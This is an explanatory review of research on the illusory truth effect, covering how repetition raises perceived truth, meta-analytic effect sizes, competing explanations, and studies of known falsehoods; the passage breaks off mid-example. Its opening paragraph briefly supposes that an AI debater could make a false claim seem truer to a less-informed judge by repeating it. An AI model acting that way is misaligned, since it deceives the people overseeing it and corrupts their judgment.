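# The illusory truth effect: repetition, prior knowledge and warnings

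## What the illusory truth effect is and how it is measured

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a claim they have encountered before as truer than comparable claims they are encountering for the first time, whether the claim is true or false. Psychologists also call it the truth effect or the repetition-induced truth effect. They have studied it mostly with trivia, but much of their interest lies in settings where people hear the same unchecked claim repeatedly, such as advertising, rumour and political propaganda. A newer setting is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Claims recur in the long transcript the judge reads, so if repetition alone makes a claim seem truer, a debater could make a false claim more convincing by repeating it without new evidence.

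### The standard experiment

The first study of the illusory truth effect included the false statement "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which Riesthuis and Woods (2023) quote in *That’s just like, your opinion, man*. In the exposure phase of a typical experiment today, participants see a statement like this among several dozen others. They usually do a small task with each one, such as assigning it to a subject area or rating how interesting it is. A delay of a few minutes to several days follows. Riesthuis and Woods had their participants play Tetris for five minutes.

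In the test phase, participants judge the truth of a second list of statements, often on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Half of these statements are repeated from the exposure phase, and half are new. The eight data sets that *The truth revisited* reanalyses all follow this plan. Suppose participants who have already read the divorce statement rate it 3.9 on average, while participants seeing it for the first time rate it 3.5. The illusory truth effect is this gap of 0.4 points, averaged over many statements and people.

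Researchers pick statements that sound plausible but that few participants know to be true or false. Many also swap the repeated and new statements between groups, so that a statement repeated for one group is new to another. Otherwise, a difference in ratings might only mean that the repeated statements were more believable to begin with.

Research on the effect began with Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions held two weeks apart, participants judged 60 claims about politics, sports, the arts and similar fields, marking on a scale how confident they were in the truth or falsity of each one. One set of statements appeared in every session, while the others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, and ratings of the others did not change.

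### Two measures and a common unit

These results allow two comparisons, which Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, call the between-items and within-items criteria. The between-items criterion compares repeated statements with new ones in the same test phase. The within-items criterion compares a participant's first and second ratings of the same statement. The between-items comparison depends on how well the two sets of statements are matched. The within-items comparison avoids that problem, but participants must judge the truth of each statement at the first reading, which weakens the later effect. Most studies since 2006 use the between-items criterion.

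Raw differences in ratings do not travel well from one study to another, because researchers record judgments in so many ways: as true or false, on scales with four, six or seven points, or on a slider from 0 to 100. Meta-analysts therefore divide the difference by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. One such standardised difference is Hedges' g. For the usual design, in which the same people rate both repeated and new statements, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, compute it in three steps:

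SD_within = SD_diff / √(2(1 − r))

d = (mean for repeated − mean for new) / SD_within

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n − 1) − 1))

SD_diff is the standard deviation, across participants, of the difference between each person's two averages, r is the correlation between those averages, and n is the number of participants. The last line reduces d slightly because d tends to be too high in small samples. In an invented study with 40 participants, averages of 4.0 and 3.6, an SD_diff of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, d is 0.50 and g is 0.49. A g of 0.37 means that the average rating for repeated statements is 0.37 standard deviations above the average for new ones and, if the ratings follow a bell curve, higher than about 64% of the ratings of new statements.

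### How large the effect is

Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found a larger effect between items (0.50) than within items (0.39), according to the summary in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). Henderson and colleagues doubt that these numbers are sound. Of the 51 studies, 23 reported no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues used an estimate from the studies that did. Dechêne and colleagues also ran no formal test for publication bias, the tendency of studies with null results to go unpublished. Henderson and colleagues had planned a new meta-analysis but abandoned it when a pilot showed how little the older papers report. They concluded that nobody could validly pool the entire literature.

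Ye and colleagues pooled a large part of this research, covering 182 studies from 99 articles, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. They kept only between-items comparisons and left out studies in which participants saw or heard a statement more than once before the test. Since one study often contributes several effects from the same people, they used a three-level model, which separates variation within studies from variation between them. Because of missing values, they had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of the effects and the correlation r for 282. To see how much this mattered, they reran the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible values.

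Small studies showed larger effects than big ones, as expected if small studies are published mainly when they succeed. Ye and colleagues corrected for this with PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), which fits a line through the effect sizes against their squared standard errors and estimates the effect where the standard error is zero, as in an imaginary study of unlimited size. The corrected estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Under the other assumptions about missing values, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. The first version of the article had no such correction, and a statistical reviewer objected in the accompanying *Peer Review File* that its estimates were therefore probably too high.

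The Truth Effect Database (TED), an open collection of individual truth judgments, gives a very different estimate. Its running online meta-analysis, *An overview of TED*, reports a pooled effect of g = 0.70. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) lists 59 studies from 29 publications, with 12,249 participants and 808,231 trials.

| Source | Studies pooled | Criterion | Correction for small-study effects | Estimate (95% interval) |
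|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dechêne and colleagues | 51 in all | within items | none | 0.39 (0.30–0.49) |
| Dechêne and colleagues | 51 in all | between items | none | 0.50 (0.43–0.57) |
| Ye and colleagues | 182 | between items | PEESE | 0.37 (0.30–0.44) |
| Truth Effect Database | 49 | between items | none | 0.70 (0.56–0.84) |

Several differences between the analyses help explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.70. TED's figure is not corrected for small-study effects, and Ye and colleagues' average was noticeably higher before they made that correction. TED also includes only studies with publicly released raw data, which Lesche and Stump warn is a biased selection. TED's analysis counts a statement as repeated however many times the participant has seen it, while Ye and colleagues included only statements seen once before. Their data also include conditions in which participants judged truth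 at the first reading or saw a sign that the statement was false, which lowered the average. Assumptions about missing values probably explain little of the gap, since even the most favourable one gave only 0.44.

It is unclear how much of the gap each cause explains. In Ye and colleagues' data, 55% of the variation is between studies and another 30% is within them (measured by I²), and PEESE becomes less accurate when studies differ this much. If small studies show bigger effects for a legitimate reason, such as tighter control in the laboratory, the correction removes part of the real effect. So 0.37 is best taken as a cautious average over a very mixed set of experiments, and 0.70 as the uncorrected estimate from a selected group of recent studies.

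Lesche and Stump fitted a model to all of TED's raw judgments on graded scales and found that repetition raised the rating by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% credible interval 0.07 to 0.10). On a scale from 1 to 6, that is a little under half a point. The exact value depends on what they mean by "maximum-normalized" ratings. It is 0.48 points if they divided each rating by the maximum, and 0.40 if they first subtracted the minimum, so that a 1 becomes 0 and a 6 becomes 1. If Ye and colleagues' corrected figure applies to ratings with the same spread, the shift would be between a fifth and a quarter of a point.

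When participants could answer only "true" or "false", the odds of answering "true" were 1.87 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones. Based on the model's coefficients, an average participant calls an average new statement true about 51% of the time and an average repeated one about 66%.

Whether a fraction of a point matters depends on the statement's initial rating. Riesthuis and Woods set 0.2 points on a seven-point scale as the smallest shift worth caring about, because it can move an ambiguous statement, one rated near the middle, to the "true" side. A claim that people firmly reject would need a much larger shift. The shift also varies between people. In Lesche and Stump's model, its standard deviation across participants is 0.10, which is larger than the average shift. If individual shifts follow a bell curve, about one participant in five rates repeated statements the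 same as new ones or lower.

### What the studies are made of

The systematic map by Henderson and colleagues catalogues the literature up to early 2020 and covers 181 studies in 93 articles. Three quarters of the studies used trivia statements, more than half tested students, and 64% took place in a laboratory or classroom. In 85%, participants saw each statement only once in the exposure phase. Most studies held exposure and test in a single session, and only 6% of the tests came more than a month after exposure. Most studies (82%) repeated the statements word for word, while 4% repeated the gist in other words. Only 15 studies checked whether participants already knew the answers. All the published work came from institutions in 12 Western countries, nearly half of it from the United States.

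So the typical finding comes from students who read an obscure fact once and read the same sentence again within the hour. There is less evidence on longer gaps, but it also shows an effect. Ye and colleagues collected 41 effects from tests given more than a week after exposure and found an average of 0.25, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.44.

Of the 129 studies in the map that reported an overall test of the effect, 124 (96%) claimed to find it. Henderson and colleagues regard this as a warning sign. Even if the effect were real in every study, we would expect 96% of the studies to find it only if they had, on average, a 96% chance of detecting it, and estimates of that chance for psychology as a whole are below 50%. Henderson and colleagues add that registered reports, which journals accept before the results are in, support their hypotheses only 44% of the time in psychology.

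The comparison is somewhat unfair to this field. Nearly all these experiments compare each participant with themselves, which takes far fewer people than comparing two groups. With the average laboratory sample of 89 participants, a true effect of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two averages, an experiment would succeed about nine times in ten. But many samples were much smaller, and the smallest had 12 people, so some failures are probably missing from the record. Unpublished studies in the map succeeded about as often as published ones, which suggests that selection by journals is not the only reason failures are missing.

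### Opinions and headlines

Trivia is convenient because people tend not to care much about it, but the effect also occurs with rumours, product claims, moral judgments and health information, according to a recent review in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.47 for claims that nobody can verify, such as opinions and marketing lines, though the second average is based on only 12 effects. For news headlines the average was 0.17, with an interval that barely excludes zero. They suggest that the effect may be smaller for headlines because many researchers did not choose them for ambiguity, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard.

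A 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues did not establish that repetition makes opinions seem truer, although Riesthuis and Woods count about 55 articles that cite it as proof. The relevant statistical test missed significance (p < 0.07), and Arkes and colleagues had not analysed opinions separately. Riesthuis and Woods then tested the effect in three experiments with 552 participants. When participants sorted statements by topic in the exposure phase, they rated repeated opinions as truer than new ones. When they instead had to say whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, repetition did not raise the truth ratings of statements they had classed as opinions. It even lowered the truth ratings of general opinions that participants had recognised as opinions, such as one calling the refrigerator the greatest invention of the 1700s.

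## Why repetition makes a claim seem true

Reading the same sentence twice gives no new evidence for it, so the higher truth rating needs another explanation. In *Truth by Repetition*, Unkelbach, Koch and colleagues (2019) review explanations based on how often people have met a statement, whether they recognise it, how familiar it feels and how coherently its parts connect in memory. The two accounts researchers now discuss most, processing fluency and referential theory, describe what repetition does in the reader's mind. A newer account is based on the reader's surroundings. If most sources tell the truth, believing repeated claims more may be a sensible habit.

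### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a statement feels to read or understand. According to the fluency account, reading a statement once makes it easier to read again. In the test phase, participants feel this ease but do not connect it with the exposure phase. They associate ease with truth from long experience, so they rate the repeated statement as truer. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, describe ease as a cue that people can feel directly and use to judge truth, which they cannot observe.

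If this is right, anything that makes a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer, even at the first reading. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. They had read none of the statements before, so repetition cannot have caused the difference.

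Legible lettering made only a small difference, about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas Dechêne and colleagues' average for repetition was 0.50. Legibility affects only perceptual fluency, the ease of taking in the words. Repetition also affects conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean, which may explain why its effect is larger.

The last step of the account, the learned association between ease and truth, can also be tested. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, reasoned that if people learn this association, they can also learn the opposite one. His first experiment varied ease directly and found the usual result, that easier statements seemed truer. The second added a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false and difficult ones true, and participants then judged easy statements as less true. The third trained participants with colour contrast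 and tested them with repetition. The reversed association carried over, so repeated statements seemed less true.

Unkelbach and Stahl came to a compatible conclusion in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. Repetition automatically makes a claim easier to process, but people can change how they interpret that ease. This is important evidence for the fluency account, because a fixed preference for familiar things would not reverse after a short training session.

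But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found the reversal harder to produce with repetition than with colour contrast. What participants learned from colours also failed to carry over to repeated statements, unlike in Unkelbach's third experiment. If one general feeling of ease caused both effects, what people learned about it from colours should apply to repetition too. These results suggest that repetition does more than make a sentence easy to read.

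A statement feels easy mainly when others around it feel harder, which is why Hassan and Barber mixed repeated and new statements in their test phase. The effect should therefore also shrink when one group judges only repeated statements and another only new ones, but this prediction remains almost untested. Ye and colleagues found only five effects from such designs. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether the effect shrinks.

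### Links in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose that a statement seems true when it activates many mutually consistent links in memory. The words of a statement call up concepts that the reader already has, which Unkelbach and Rom call its references. Some concepts are strongly linked. Hassan and Barber give "student" and "teacher" as an example, and "sailor" and "secretary" as a pair without a strong link.

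One statement in the first study of the effect was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Someone reading it for the first time may never have connected divorce with technology, but reading it creates a link between the two. At the second reading, the thought of divorce brings technical progress to mind, so the statement matches what the reader remembers. The reader takes this match as a sign that the statement is true, although the link came only from the statement itself.

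Unkelbach and Rom ran five experiments. In the first three, both the number of references for a repeated statement and their coherence affected how true participants thought it was. In the fourth, participants also judged new statements truer if they shared references with statements from the exposure phase. For the fifth, Unkelbach and Rom created conditions in which their theory predicts no effect of repetition.

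The fourth experiment is the most useful for telling the accounts apart. It shows that a claim can seem truer after earlier discussion of the same things, even if nobody made that claim before. This is hard to explain by familiarity with the sentence, which was new. Conceptual fluency explains it better, because readers understand a sentence more easily when they have just been thinking about its subject.

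Shared concepts are probably not enough on their own to make a claim seem truer. Ye and colleagues report Udry and Barber's argument that the repeated statements must also have the same meaning. For example, someone might read that every society has divorce, and then that only advanced societies do. The two sentences share the same concepts but conflict, so on this view reading the first does not make the second seem truer.

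Referential theory and the fluency account overlap a good deal. A statement whose parts are already linked in memory is also easier to process, so Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of coherent memory rather than a rival explanation. Most findings fit both accounts. Reber and Schwarz's colour result is an exception, because printing a statement in blue raised belief without adding any links in memory. The simplest reading of the evidence so far is that a statement can come to seem true in at least two ways, through its legibility, which has a small effect, and through its meaning, which has a larger one.

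### Inside a single judgment

Average ratings show what participants decided but little about how they decided it. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) also analysed response times, using a diffusion model. The model assumes that a person choosing between "true" and "false" gathers noisy evidence over time. It represents this evidence as a point that wanders between an upper boundary for "true" and a lower one for "false", and the person answers when the point reaches either boundary.

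The drift rate is the average speed and direction of the point's movement. If the evidence favours "true", the point drifts upwards. A response bias is a starting position closer to one boundary than the other, so the person leans towards an answer before weighing any evidence. Nondecision time is the time spent on everything else, such as taking in the words and pressing the key.

If v is the drift rate, a the distance between the boundaries, b the height of the starting point above "false", and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of answering "true" is

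P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vb)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

When v is zero, this becomes b / a. If the boundaries are 2 units apart, a person who starts halfway and has no drift says "true" 50% of the time. Raising the drift rate to 0.33 increases this to 66%, as does leaving the drift at zero and moving the starting point from 1 to 1.32. Lesche and Stump's estimates for the Truth Effect Database were similar, at 51% for new statements and 66% for repeated ones. Either change could produce such percentages, but response times can be used to tell them apart. With a higher drift rate and a central start, "true" and "false" answers take equally long on average, whereas with a raised starting point, "true" answers are faster.

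In the first experiment by Stump and colleagues, 75 participants judged new and repeated statements ten minutes and one week after exposure. Repetition raised the drift rate towards "true", moved the starting point towards "true" and shortened nondecision time. All three changes were smaller after a week. Stump and colleagues take the faster drift as a sign of conceptual fluency and the shorter nondecision time as a sign of perceptual fluency.

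In the second experiment, 81 participants read a question, then saw a one-word answer and judged whether it was right, so Stump and colleagues could time the reading and the judgment separately. People read repeated questions faster. When the model included only the time after the answer appeared, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but the bias towards "true" remained. When the model also included the reading time, repetition affected the drift rate again. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may start gathering evidence while they are still reading the question.

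That possibility also complicates how to interpret the bias. If participants had already collected some evidence before the answer appeared, it would appear in the model as a head start, so the bias is not necessarily a blind preference for saying "true" to anything familiar. The faster drift does not decide between fluency and referential theory either, because coherent links in memory could supply the evidence just as well as a feeling of ease could. The study does rule out the account that repetition only speeds up reading and does not affect the decision.

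### Repetition as evidence

In all the explanations so far, people mistake a side effect of having read something for a reason to believe it. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) disputes that this is a mistake. If a source usually tells the truth but sometimes errs, a true claim is more likely to come up again than a false one, so a listener who believes repeated claims more will be right more often.

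Their model is a form of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A source chooses what to say from z possible true statements and w possible false ones, and its credibility is α. In the simplest reading of the model, each true statement is α times as likely to come up as each false one. The chance that the next statement is one particular true claim is α / (zα + w), and for one particular false claim it is 1 / (zα + w). Each hearing therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by α. After n hearings,

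odds that the claim is true = starting odds × αⁿ

The starting odds depend on how plausible the claim sounded to begin with.

Suppose a source could make 50 true and 50 false statements, and α is 4. Then (4 × 50) / (4 × 50 + 50), or 80%, of what it says is true. If a listener initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 1. They rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, after one hearing and 16 to 1, or 94%, after two. The table shows the listener's belief for this source, for claims with different starting points, and for a source whose statements are mostly false.

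| Times heard | Reliable source (α = 4), claim starts at 50% | Reliable source, claim starts at 10% | Reliable source, claim starts at 90% | Unreliable source (α = 1/4), claim starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% | 97% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 64% | 99% | 6% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 99.8% | 2% |

Orchinik and colleagues' explanation requires a source that is sometimes wrong but right more often than not. If the source never erred, repetition would add nothing after the first hearing. If it were right as often as wrong, repetition would carry no information, and if it were mostly wrong, repetition should lower belief.

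The model reproduces several findings that earlier researchers had treated as quirks. When a listener starts out 50% confident in a claim, each additional repetition raises that confidence by less. A single hearing raises confidence more for an implausible claim (from 10% to 31%) than for a plausible one (from 90% to 97%). The model also treats a source's not having made a claim as evidence against it, which explains why people believe new statements less. If a source has made 50 statements and the claim was not among them, a listener who started at 50% should drop to about 35%.

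This argument's weak point is its assumption that each hearing of a claim provides independent evidence. Hearing one person repeat a claim five times gives little more evidence than hearing it once, whereas five people who checked it separately provide five pieces of evidence. Showing a sentence in the exposure phase of an experiment and again in the test phase adds no evidence for it, so a participant who believes it more because of the repetition is making an error, even if the habit behind the error is a good one. Orchinik and colleagues acknowledge that repetition in the laboratory may differ from repetition outside it.

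The first experiment tested the main prediction by changing the quality of the source. In it, 4,966 participants saw 16 news headlines in three rounds and said each time whether they would like, comment on or share them. In the high-quality condition 12 of the 16 headlines were true, and in the low-quality condition only 4 were. All participants then rated 18 headlines, including six they had already seen, on a 100-point scale of belief. Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points overall, and the quality of the source changed this effect by 1.5 points. In the second experiment, 2,484 participants read statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Whether a participant trusted the speaker predicted the size of the repetition effect better than whether a statement was familiar, interesting, surprising or plausible.

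A later preprint, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect: A Rational Foundation for Repetition Effects*, reports a preregistered experiment with 4,947 participants, in which the effect was again much smaller when most headlines were false. More than half of the participants in that condition showed no effect at all, and some believed repeated headlines less. The fluency account is consistent with this, since Unkelbach had already shown that people can learn to distrust claims that are easy to process. But his participants went through a learning phase designed to reverse the association between ease and truth, whereas in the preprint's experiment, seeing mostly false headlines was enough to weaken the effect.

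Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis provides only weak evidence against the rational account. Across 339 effect sizes, the proportion of true statements in an experiment made no detectable difference to the effect. Going from no true statements to only true ones changed the estimate by −0.02, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.35. But that interval is wide enough to include a change as large as the average effect. Most of these experiments also used trivia that participants could not check. People who cannot tell which statements are false cannot learn that the source is poor, though headlines give them a better chance.

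*Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) further supports the general idea. The researchers asked participants whether statements were being used as fake news on social media. Repetition made participants more inclined to say yes, whether the statements were true or false. When the researchers asked about falsehood without giving any context, repetition made statements seem less false.

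Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret repetition according to what it usually signals in the setting they have in mind. They reject the idea that ease of processing feels pleasant and pushes people towards whichever answer is positive, because "fake news" is hardly a positive label. They also reject the idea that repetition strengthens any judgment people are asked to make, because it should then have made the statements seem more false in the neutral setting too. Both the fluency account and the rational account fit these results with little adjustment, provided that people have learned from experience that falsehoods are common on social media.

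### The number of repetitions

Most experiments repeat a statement only once, which shows that belief rises but not how it changes with further repetition. Hassan and Barber tested larger numbers of repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 participants rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, which appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones from 1 to 6. A second experiment with 57 participants used up to 27 repetitions. All the statements were true but obscure.

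| Times shown in the exposure phase | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.51 points in one experiment and 0.62 in the other. The next eight showings together added 0.42 and 0.52. After nine, no further increase was statistically significant. To compare a straight line with a logarithmic curve, Hassan and Barber correlated each participant's ratings with the number of showings and with its logarithm. The logarithm correlated more strongly, averaging 0.52 against 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

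Hassan and Barber infer that belief should in principle keep rising forever, in ever smaller steps, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Their averages do not really support this. On a logarithmic curve where the first showing adds 0.62 points, going from 9 showings to 27 would add about 0.92, but the actual gain was 0.09. The curve therefore flattens faster than a logarithm, and the data are equally compatible with a ceiling somewhere below 5. The experiment shows only that a logarithm fits better than a straight line.

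Earlier studies broadly found that the first repetitions raise a claim's perceived truth the most, according to Hassan and Barber's review. Arkes and colleagues had people rate the same statements in six sessions and found a reliable rise only between the first and the second. Hawkins and colleagues found shrinking increases up to four repetitions. DiFonzo and colleagues found the same pattern up to nine, though they used only one rumour for each number of repetitions.

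All three accounts predict that each further repetition adds less to how true a claim seems. For fluency, Hassan and Barber point out that neurons respond less each time something is repeated, but the drop gets smaller each time, and there is a limit to how easy reading can become. In referential theory, a link that is already strong gains little from another reading. In the rational account, a listener who is already 94% sure can't become much surer. Varying the number of repetitions therefore does not distinguish between the accounts, at least for plausible trivia.

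Implausible claims might help distinguish the rational model from the fluency account. In the rational model's table, a claim that starts at 10% gains 21 points from the first hearing and 33 from the second, so the curve gets steeper before it flattens. The fluency account gives no reason to expect this pattern. Hassan and Barber's statements all started near the middle of the scale, where the rational model doesn't predict it either.

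Repetition can also work against a claim. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, participants read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system claimed one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Statistical modelling suggested that repetition itself raised belief in the claim, but also led readers to see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, so that they trusted the speaker less and resisted by lowering their ratings. Readers have no reason for such suspicion when they see trivia in a random list, because nobody appears to want them to believe it. The rational account fits this result well if readers assume that a speaker who keeps returning to a point has a reason other than its truth for doing so. Fluency theorists have to add a second process to explain the result.

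### The delay before judging

The 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the time between exposure and test, although one would expect the effect to fade as ease, familiarity and memory do. That comparison was almost entirely between different studies with different materials. To measure the change directly, Henderson, Simons and Barr ran a new experiment, which they published as a registered report, *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021).

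In the exposure phase, participants from the United Kingdom sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic. Immediately afterwards, they rated the truth of 16 of these, mixed with 16 new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They did the same a day, a week and a month later, with different statements each time. The analysis included 567 people, of whom 507 completed all four tests.

Repeated statements were rated 0.68 points higher than new ones in the immediate test, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. More than two fifths of the effect disappeared within a day, and about a fifth remained after a month. New statements averaged between 4.12 and 4.14 throughout. The share of participants who rated repeated statements higher fell from 75% to 61% over the month.

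The effect was largest when participants were tested immediately, which supports the ordinary version of the fluency account. It counts against a more elaborate version in which people discount the ease of processing a statement if they know where that ease comes from. On that version, the effect should start small, because participants tested immediately are the most likely to notice that they have just read the statement. The results also contradict the idea that people forget they read a statement in the experiment and come to think they learned it elsewhere, since such forgetting takes time and should make the effect grow over the weeks.

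Other direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. Henderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder that found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. The task in the exposure phase is one likely reason. People who have just judged whether a statement is true tend to stick to their first answer, which can hide the effect until they forget that answer. Henderson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to sort statements by topic.

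Ye and colleagues' averages also leave doubt about whether the effect declines steadily with delay. The average effect was 0.46 for tests immediately after exposure, 0.33 for later the same day, 0.36 for up to a week, and 0.25 beyond that. After adjustment for other differences between studies, the effect was still smaller later the same day than within the week. I give the longitudinal study more weight here because it varied only the delay and kept the people, the task and the type of statement the same.

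The rational account in its present form has trouble explaining the decline, because a listener who updates on evidence has no reason to become less sure of a claim just because a month has passed. Orchinik and colleagues could add that people forget what they have heard, so that belief drifts back towards its starting point. The speed of the decline would then depend on memory, which their model does not cover. Referential theory needs a similar addition to specify how fast the links weaken.

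### The same claim in other words

Ye and colleagues compared experiments that repeated statements word for word with experiments that reworded them but kept the meaning. The average effect was 0.36 for identical wording and 0.63 for reworded statements, though the difference was not significant after they adjusted for other features of the studies. If repetition worked mainly by making particular words easy to read, rewording should have removed much of the effect.

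The illusory truth effect appears to survive a change of wording. This favours explanations based on meaning, such as conceptual fluency and referential theory, over perceptual fluency, which can't account for the finding on its own. The average effect is larger for reworded claims, but this isn't enough to conclude that rewording strengthens the effect. That average comes from 16 effects, against 350 for identical wording, and its interval runs from 0.35 to 0.91. The experiments also differ in other ways.

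The effect can extend beyond paraphrases to claims that people could infer from what they have read. For example, someone who reads that one river is longer than a second, and that the second is longer than a third, has not read that the first is longer than the third, but the sentences have already linked all three rivers in memory. In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) use referential theory to explain why participants gave such inferred statements higher truth ratings. These statements are also relevant to the rational account, because a credible source that asserts the first two claims has given evidence for the third. Rewording alone does not distinguish the rational account from the others, because its model concerns claims rather than sentences.

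### What the accounts leave open

The three accounts predict the direction of the effect but not its size. A single reading a week earlier added 0.51 and 0.62 points to truth ratings in Hassan and Barber's two experiments, on a six-point scale. Henderson and colleagues found an increase of 0.27 after the same delay, on a seven-point scale. The two teams used different statements, different exposure tasks and participants from different countries. Any of these differences might matter, and the accounts don't help determine which do.

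Evidence on how long people spend on the first reading also fits either explanation. In Ye and colleagues' data, effects were larger when participants saw each statement for more than five seconds in the exposure phase (0.48) than when they saw it for five seconds or less (0.39) or at their own pace (0.34), but these differences became uncertain under other assumptions about missing values. Longer reading could make a statement easier to process later, or it could give the reader more time to link its concepts. Ye and colleagues know of no earlier work that had isolated the duration of the first reading.

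Hassan and Barber also could not tell whether nine showings close together have as much effect as nine spread over the hour, because they showed the repetitions in random order and did not record that order. They mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which spaced repetitions had the larger effect. The simple version of the rational model cannot explain such a difference, because it includes only the number of times a person hears a claim, not the timing.

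Finally, the accounts describe an average reader, but the effect varies between people. In the longitudinal study, 85% of participants rated repeated statements as truer across all four tests combined. The effect was larger in participants aged around 50 than in those around 25 in the immediate test (0.76 against 0.59), but smaller after a month (0.11 against 0.18). Henderson and colleagues suggest that weaker memory might explain both differences, but the analysis was exploratory. Carefulness, measured by how accurately people had sorted the statements by topic, explained only about half a percent of the variation in the effect.

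## Experiments with claims that readers know to be false

For decades, researchers assumed that the illusory truth effect occurs only when readers are unsure whether a statement is true. A sense of ease or familiarity may sway readers who have no idea, but those who know the answer should rely on their memory instead. Dechêne and colleagues wrote in their 2010 meta-analysis that "the only constraint seems to be that the statements have to be ambiguous". On this view, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean will reject the claim that the Atlantic is, however often it is repeated. The assumption seemed so reasonable that hardly anyone tested it before 2015.

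### Knowing the answer and rating the statement

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with general-knowledge statements, half of them about things people usually know. One false statement was that the short, pleated skirt Scots wear is a sari. After the exposure and test phases, participants answered a question about each topic, such as what that skirt is called. Anyone who answered "kilt" evidently knew the sari statement was false.

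This let the researchers use either norms, which show how many people in earlier samples answered a question correctly, or each participant's own answers to decide what counted as known. Participants rated truth on a six-point scale in the first experiment and answered "true" or "false" in the second.

Repetition raised the perceived truth of known and unknown statements alike, whichever definition of knowledge the researchers used. Another false statement named the Minotaur, rather than the cyclops, as the one-eyed giant of Greek mythology. Even participants who later correctly named the cyclops rated this statement as truer if they had read it before. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues call this knowledge neglect, the failure to use knowledge stored in memory. A model they fitted to the answers from the second experiment suggested that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily they process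 it, even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this conclusion.

Repetition can raise the truth rating of a known falsehood, meaning a false statement that contradicts something the participant demonstrably knows, without making anyone believe it. A participant might rate the sari statement 1.5 out of 6 when it is new and 1.9 when it is repeated, and still be calling it false. Belief requires at least that the rating crosses the middle of the scale, or that the answer changes from "false" to "true".

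Some answers in the second experiment did change in that way, so repetition led some people to call a known falsehood true. That doesn't mean they came to believe that Scots wear saris. A question about the skirt's name makes people search their memory for it, whereas a statement that supplies a name does not. Someone reading quickly can accept "sari" without checking it and still answer "kilt" a few minutes later, without having changed their mind about Scottish dress.

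### Measuring knowledge first

In *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, Fazio (2020) set out to fix a weakness in the 2015 experiments. Participants in those experiments answered the knowledge questions after reading the repeated statements, so repetition could affect who counted as knowing the answer. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable.

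A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose 100 readers know the word "kilt" before the experiment. Sixty know it firmly and would rate the sari statement 1.5 when it is new, and forty are hazy and would rate it 3.0, for an average of 2.1. Now suppose repetition adds 0.3 to everyone's rating but also confuses 20 of the hazy readers, who then answer the later question wrongly. The researchers no longer count those 20 as knowing the word. The remaining 80 average about 2.18, so a true gain of 0.3 looks like a gain of less than 0.1.

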